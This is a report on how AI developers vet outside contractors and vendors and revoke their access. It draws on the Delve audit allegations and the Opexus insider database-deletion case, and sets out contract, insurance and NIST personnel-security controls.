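LiteLLM, the software through which hackers reached the data vendor Mercor, had obtained its security certifications through Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for audits. An anonymous accuser, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that the start-up hosted web pages listing security measures that companies had never put in place. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services, lists further allegations, including that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance and invented evidence.

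According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked audit reports were nearly identical and shared the same typing error. Companies differ in their systems and staff, so an auditor who had really tested hundreds of them should have found different problems. Similar wording alone is weak evidence, because auditors use templates. Delve also promised compliance in days, which WeMoral says normally takes six to twelve months.

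Delve's founder has denied the allegations, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. WeMoral reports that the chief executive called the source a hacker, not a whistleblower. DeepDelver later published a video and Slack messages as supposed proof of faked evidence, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*. The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and customers or others harmed by the alleged fraud began a class action. No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

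After the attack on its software, LiteLLM dropped Delve. It said it would seek new certifications through Vanta, a Delve competitor, and choose an independent auditor itself.

Nobody has shown that a false audit caused the LiteLLM attack, and an honest auditor might have missed the weakness too. An audit report covers a past period and a defined set of systems, so it cannot guarantee that the next software release is clean. The vendor usually pays the auditor, which gives both a reason to want a quick pass.

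A developer can check a vendor's audit report without repeating the whole audit. It can contact the auditor to confirm that the report is genuine, then ask the vendor for a small sample of evidence, such as the dates when it closed the accounts of the last five people who left. OpenAI's standard terms let it request logs from a supplier and, until a year after the contract ends, inspect the supplier's records and premises on reasonable notice.

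### What public rules and safety policies add

Public rules on outside staff are much less detailed than these contracts. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers to protect their most advanced models against insiders as well as outside attackers. Its security measures include background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change an unreleased model's weights, or who might reasonably gain that access. Developers may replace these checks with another measure that achieves the same aim. The checks don't cover annotators who only send prompts, and it is unclear whether a cloud provider's administrators count as contractors.

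California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. It lets developers choose their vetting and vendor controls. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on developers' published safety plans.

Developers' safety policies have left out some insiders. When Anthropic adopted stronger security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its standard had to stop. These included people with access to systems that process the weights, who are best placed to steal them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. RAND did not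 design SL2 to stop insiders, so Google could follow that recommendation and still be exposed to a dishonest technician.

In the November 2024 version of its *OSA Security Measures*, OpenAI promises its customers that it will use written contracts and security assessments for vendors that receive customer data. This promise does not cover vendors that handle only OpenAI's weights or research.

### What compensation can repair

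If a supplier causes the loss of a customer list by breaking the security rules, OpenAI's standard terms require it to repay OpenAI for legally required notices, call-centre support and credit monitoring, up to the contract's cap. None of this money goes to customers, so one who loses savings to an impostor has to make a separate claim.

Most of the harm from stolen weights would not be billed to anyone. A rival could save years of research, or a hostile state could use the model for cyberattacks against people who have no contract with anyone involved. Anthropic's agreement with contractor companies does not cap damages for a breach of confidentiality, which is much stronger than a promise to pay for credit monitoring. But an unlimited claim is worth only what the vendor and its insurer can pay. Anthropic's standard minimum for general liability insurance is $1 million per incident, or 0.5%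 of the roughly $200 million that Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train. The standard insurance requirements cover injuries and property damage and do not specifically include data breaches, though Anthropic can require more insurance for a particular project.

Claims against individual contractors are worth even less. Anthropic's agreement with them caps liability at the fees it owes for the work, with no exception for leaked secrets. If Anthropic owed a contractor $50,000, the cap would be one four-thousandth of Gemini Ultra's training cost. A court might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate theft, but few people could pay for a loss much larger than the cap.

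The developer can also ask a court to order someone to stop using a stolen file. To support such a request, Anthropic's agreement states that a violation may cause "irreparable harm", the usual ground for such an order. An order could work against a former contractor or a competitor with offices in the same country, but it would not stop an anonymous buyer or a foreign intelligence service.

A contract can still deter carelessness, because vendors fear losing a large client. Mixpanel lost OpenAI as a client within weeks of its breach. The threat is weaker when demand for a vendor's services is strong, as Mercor's growth after losing Meta suggests, and it does little to deter a worker who has taken a bribe and plans to quit.

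The contract should require the vendor to work with model weights on the developer's own systems and forbid it to hold a copy. The developer can enforce that rule with technical limits, but it has no sure way to check a vendor's certificate that a copy has been deleted.

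## How are outside workers vetted, and how fast is their access removed?

An outside worker's employer usually runs the background check and is the first to know when the worker leaves. The AI developer learns about both second-hand, or third-hand if a subcontractor employs the worker. In a well-documented case outside the AI industry, the US government contractor Opexus hired twin brothers without learning that both had been to prison for hacking. When it fired them in February 2025, it closed one brother's account but left the other's open. One of the fired brothers allegedly deleted about 96 databases.

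### How a check gets lost on the way up

Suppose a developer hires a data vendor, which hires a staffing firm in another country. The background check might then go like this:

1. The developer's contract requires the vendor to screen everyone on the project.
2. The vendor puts the same requirement in its contract with the staffing firm.
3. The staffing firm pays a screening company to confirm the worker's identity and search criminal records.
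4. The staffing firm tells the vendor that the worker passed.
5. The vendor sends the developer a list of names, or only a headcount.

The screening an outside worker has passed can range from a search of ten years of court records to a quick look at an identity card, depending on the contracts. A customer that sets no requirements gets whatever screening the vendor chose, according to UpGuard's *PS-7*, a security company's guide to the federal rules.

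The staffing firm may earn nothing until the worker starts, so it may send the worker to the project before the background check is finished. If the check finds a problem, the firm may move the worker to a less careful client and tell nobody. A developer can prevent some of this by refusing to open an account for the worker until it knows who ran the check, when, in which country and how many years it covered.

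### What Opexus missed

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter had committed their earlier crimes as outside workers. According to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a republished Bloomberg investigation, Muneeb stole thousands of credit card numbers from a cosmetics company's website while a contractor at the Department of Homeland Security. Sohaib, an IT support contractor at the State Department, took passport and visa records. The brothers also planned to install a device there for remote access. Both pleaded guilty in 2015. Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months and Sohaib to two years, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

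Opexus told CyberScoop that it had run seven-year background checks on both brothers, in line with industry standards. It hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024, more than eight years after their guilty pleas, so the convictions fell outside the period checked. But Muneeb was probably still in prison when that period began, and asking him to account for all of it would have revealed a gap. A web search for the brothers' names would also have turned up news coverage of the case.

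Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. That would have revealed both men's convictions when they applied, but would no longer have done so by the end of 2025. For a job with access to many customers' data, searching further back for computer crimes makes more sense than using one fixed period for every offence.

Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that certain security clearances would come through. He said they never did, and that the company kept moving him from task to task. Opexus declined to comment. If his account is true, he was working on government systems while a check his job required was incomplete.

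Sohaib had been at Opexus, which more than 45 federal agencies used, for almost a year before a customer found the convictions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, found them because it didn't rely on Opexus's check and ran its own before letting him work with its inspector general's office. FDIC officials then warned Opexus's security chief that the brothers were insider threats, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

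### Workers hired under someone else's name

A criminal-record search doesn't help if the applicant uses another person's identity. In June 2025, US prosecutors described a scheme that had placed North Korean IT workers in remote jobs at more than 100 American companies, using the identities of more than 80 Americans. Accomplices in the United States kept the companies' laptops in their homes so that workers abroad appeared to log in from American addresses. An overseas accomplice allegedly took export-controlled technical data from one victim, a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

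The following month a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for hosting laptops in a similar scheme, which affected more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million, much of it in wages. The workers seem to have mainly been earning money for the North Korean government, but workers with that motive can still copy files.

When a worker uses a real American's identity, the record search covers that American, who may have done nothing wrong, so extending it from seven years to ten does not help catch the impostor. People who buy annotators' accounts exploit the same weakness. The employer has to check that the worker is the person named on the identity document, for example by having new workers collect their laptops in person and show identification. Unannounced video calls can later reveal whether the same person is still doing the work. The employer can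 also look for remote-control software on the laptop and for several workers' laptops at one address.

This is harder through a chain of vendors, because the developer may never meet the worker and may not know where the worker's laptop is. The developer can ask to ship the laptops itself, or require the vendor to report every delivery address.

### One account closed, one left open

Opexus dismissed the brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the times:

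| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus disables Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to log in and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells his brother he is still connected |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a database and orders its deletion |
| 4:56–5:52 p.m. | Muneeb deletes about 96 databases |
| 6:22–6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

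Muneeb deleted a database roughly every 35 seconds. When he did not know the commands, he asked an AI tool, and he also asked it how to erase the logs. Prosecutors say Sohaib had the same intentions, but he could do little himself because Opexus had closed his account five minutes earlier. Opexus has not explained why it treated the two accounts differently. It told CyberScoop that the dismissals "were not handled in an appropriate manner" and that it had retrained its personnel staff.

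Closing Muneeb's network account would have protected the databases, but the 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were already on his laptop. To protect those files, Opexus also needed to lock the laptop remotely. Three days later, an accomplice allegedly wiped both brothers' laptops by reinstalling the operating systems, which destroyed evidence. When Muneeb drove to Texas on 24 February, he still had an identity card issued by a government agency.

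The indictment alleges that he transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network, including those of people who had used the EEOC's public website. He allegedly tried them on hotel, airline and bank accounts until December 2025, ten months after losing his job. Nothing Opexus did to his account after the transfer could have stopped this. It would have had to make the website's users change their passwords, and many had used the same password elsewhere.

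A report for Opexus by the security firm Mandiant counted more than 30 deleted databases, while the indictment gives the number as 96. The deletions took several hours according to the Justice Department's press release, but the indictment says they all happened within 56 minutes. Some of the data was permanently lost. Agencies told Bloomberg that public-records requests filed during a four-day period had been "lost".

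Opexus also told customers that it had no evidence the brothers had taken sensitive customer information. But Mandiant found that Muneeb's account had copied the 1,805 files, and cybersecurity experts at one affected agency concluded that Opexus had failed to disclose the extent of the breach. The customers relied on Opexus for both the background check and the account of the damage.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that he later wrote letters from prison trying to withdraw the plea. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegally possessing firearms. The court scheduled a sentencing hearing for 16 December,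 but no sentence for either brother appears to be public.

### What the federal rules require

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers both vetting and dismissal. It applies to US federal systems, and an AI developer can adopt it voluntarily. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* reproduces the relevant controls:

- PS-7, on external personnel, tells an organisation to set security requirements for its providers' staff, put them in writing and monitor whether providers comply. Providers must report when a worker with a login or badge leaves or changes jobs.
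- PS-4, on termination, tells an organisation to disable a departing worker's access within a set time, revoke passwords and keys, hold an exit interview, recover equipment and keep control of the files the worker managed.

NIST lets each organisation choose its own deadlines. Cloudaware, a software company, publishes a copy of FedRAMP's requirements. Its *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)* gives four hours to disable access, and its *PS-7 External Personnel Security (L)(M)(H)* gives the provider 24 hours to report an outside worker's departure. FedRAMP's current page leaves both periods blank, so these figures may be out of date.

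A four-hour limit is far too slow for a hostile dismissal. Opexus could have met it by closing Muneeb's account at 8:50 p.m., about three hours after he deleted the last database. According to NIST's notes on PS-4, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, organisations sometimes disable an account before telling the worker about the dismissal. Under another control, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation that has good reason to think someone will do harm must disable that person's accounts within a set time of discovering the risk. Under such a rule, Opexus might have closed both accounts soon after the FDIC's warning, before anyone scheduled the meeting.

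### Why outsiders keep their access longer

Opexus employed the brothers and chose when to dismiss them, so it could have closed both accounts first. A developer rarely has that advantage with an outside worker. If a staffing firm dismisses an annotator, it has to tell the vendor, which tells the developer's contract manager, who tells the team that controls accounts. If the staffing firm and the vendor each have 24 hours to report the dismissal, and the developer has four hours to close the account, the annotator could keep access for 52 hours without anyone missing a deadline.

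Outside workers often leave a project without any dismissal to report. A vendor may move a worker to another client's project, perhaps a rival developer's, while still employing them. A freelancer may stop logging in. PS-7 covers transfers as well as departures for this reason, but the vendor has to recognize that a change of project counts as a transfer.

Shared accounts delay the removal of access further, because someone has to change the password and give the new one to everyone who stays, and may put it off. On the evening he was fired, Sohaib emailed dozens of government staff claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for the databases. He had reason to embarrass the company, but the FBI looked into the claim. NIST suggests that organisations consider banning shared accounts, according to G5 Cybersecurity.

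Closing a worker's login may also leave them other ways in. When someone logs in, the system usually gives their browser a session token, a temporary pass that saves them from retyping the password. If the system checks only the token, a worker with an open session can carry on until the token expires. An API key, which lets a program send requests to a model, often works without any login and may last until someone deletes it, and the worker may have copied it into a script on a personal computer. The developer therefore needs a list of each worker's sessions, keys and devices, and has to cut them all off at the same time.

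### How many accounts stay open

The number of departed workers who still have access equals the number who leave each day multiplied by the average number of days it takes to remove access. Suppose a developer has 2,000 outside workers and 20% of them leave in each 30-day month, which is 400 a month or about 13 a day. If removing access takes five days, about 67 departed workers still have it at any time, compared with about two if it takes four hours.

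| How the developer closes accounts | Average delay | Live accounts of departed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic notice, then closure within four hours | 4 hours | about 2 |
| Notice from the vendor after 24 hours, then four hours | 28 hours | about 16 |
| Notice by email or monthly invoice, handled slowly | 5 days | about 67 |
| No notice, but each account expires after 30 days | 15 days | about 200 |
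| No notice, but a review every 90 days | 45 days | about 600 |

The last two rows assume that people leave at random times, on average halfway through the period. A quarterly review like the one OpenAI requires of its suppliers is a useful backstop, but a developer that relied on it alone would remove access too slowly for a workforce like this one.

Missed departure notices leave more accounts open than delays in acting on the notices that arrive. Suppose 400 vendor workers leave each month, the vendor reports nine in ten departures, and the developer closes those accounts within four hours. About two of the reported accounts would be open at any time. The unreported accounts would add about 20 more if they expire after 30 days. Without an expiry date, they would add 40 every month until someone checks. Cutting an hour from the four-hour process would make little difference by comparison.

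Most of these accounts will never be used for harm, because most people who leave a job have no wish to attack the organization they worked for. But a stranger who steals a departed worker's password can use the account without the worker noticing.

### Closing accounts by default

Accounts usually stay open until somebody asks to close them. A developer can instead give every outside worker's account an end date, so that it closes automatically even if everyone forgets about it. NIST recommends disabling accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone or have gone unused for a set time, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*. The rule on unused accounts also covers freelancers who stop working without resigning.

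Shorter access periods leave fewer unneeded accounts active but create more work. With 2,000 workers, a 30-day limit means about 67 renewals a day, and a seven-day limit about 286. If renewing takes one click, a busy manager will soon approve renewals without checking them. The developer can reserve the shortest periods for accounts with access to sensitive systems, and renew the rest automatically if the worker is still on the vendor's weekly staff list.

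Someone needs to be responsible for each renewal, so the developer can assign every outside worker a sponsor, an employee who knows what the worker is doing and can confirm that the job continues. *PS-7 Third-party Personnel Security*, from the Texas university TAMU-CC, describes a version of this in which providers report departures to the person responsible for the contract. One sponsor cannot know what 2,000 annotators are doing, so a developer with that many would need 80 sponsors at 25 workers each. When a sponsor leaves, the developer has to transfer the sponsor's workers to someone else or suspend the workers' accounts until it does.

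Automatic notice removes most of the remaining delay. When the vendor records a departure in its personnel system, that system sends a message to the developer's account system, which closes the account without anyone having to read an email. NIST describes automatic alerts of this kind, according to STIG Viewer. FedRAMP's page lists three sets of requirements. The basic PS-4 rule applies in all three, but the automated version applies only in Class D.

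The automatic message still depends on the vendor recording the departure promptly, and a staffing firm further down the contracting chain may use a different system or none. For a planned dismissal, the vendor has to tell the developer beforehand. The contract can require them to agree on a time, so that the worker's account closes as the dismissal meeting starts.

### Who bears the cost of stricter checks

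Stricter vetting shrinks the pool of workers and can shift the cost to people who earn very little. In the earlier example, the vendor needs 400 new workers a month to replace those who leave. Assuming each check costs $50, vetting them would cost $20,000 a month, which a developer could easily pay. But if the vendor charges the workers, each would pay 7 to 10% of a month's wages, assuming they earn what TaskUs reportedly paid its support agents in India. Workers may also wait unpaid for the result, and people from countries that keep poor records may never get one. A ban on everyone with a conviction would exclude many people who pose no danger.

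The developer can avoid much of this by matching the check to the access. NIST's controls take the same approach. They rate the risk of each position, then set the screening for it. For an AI developer, the levels might look like this:

| Access | Check before it begins |
|---|---|
| Public material and harmless practice tasks | Identity |
| Annotation guidelines or answers from unreleased models | Identity matched to the live person, and a search for fraud and computer crimes |
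| Customers' data | The same, plus wider criminal records and past employers |
| Weights, keys or administrator accounts | A full check that the developer runs or reads itself, repeated regularly |

Most annotators would fall into the first two levels, and the developer can pay for their checks. The expensive checks would apply to perhaps a few dozen administrators and engineers, who earn more and can do far more damage.

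The weak point is when a worker moves from one level of access to the next. Someone hired for harmless tasks may gradually gain access to sensitive ones, as each new project adds a permission and nobody removes the old ones. The FDIC rightly checked Sohaib before giving him access to its own data, but by then he could already search the EEOC's database. On 1 February 2025, more than two weeks before his dismissal, he looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint and gave it to his brother.
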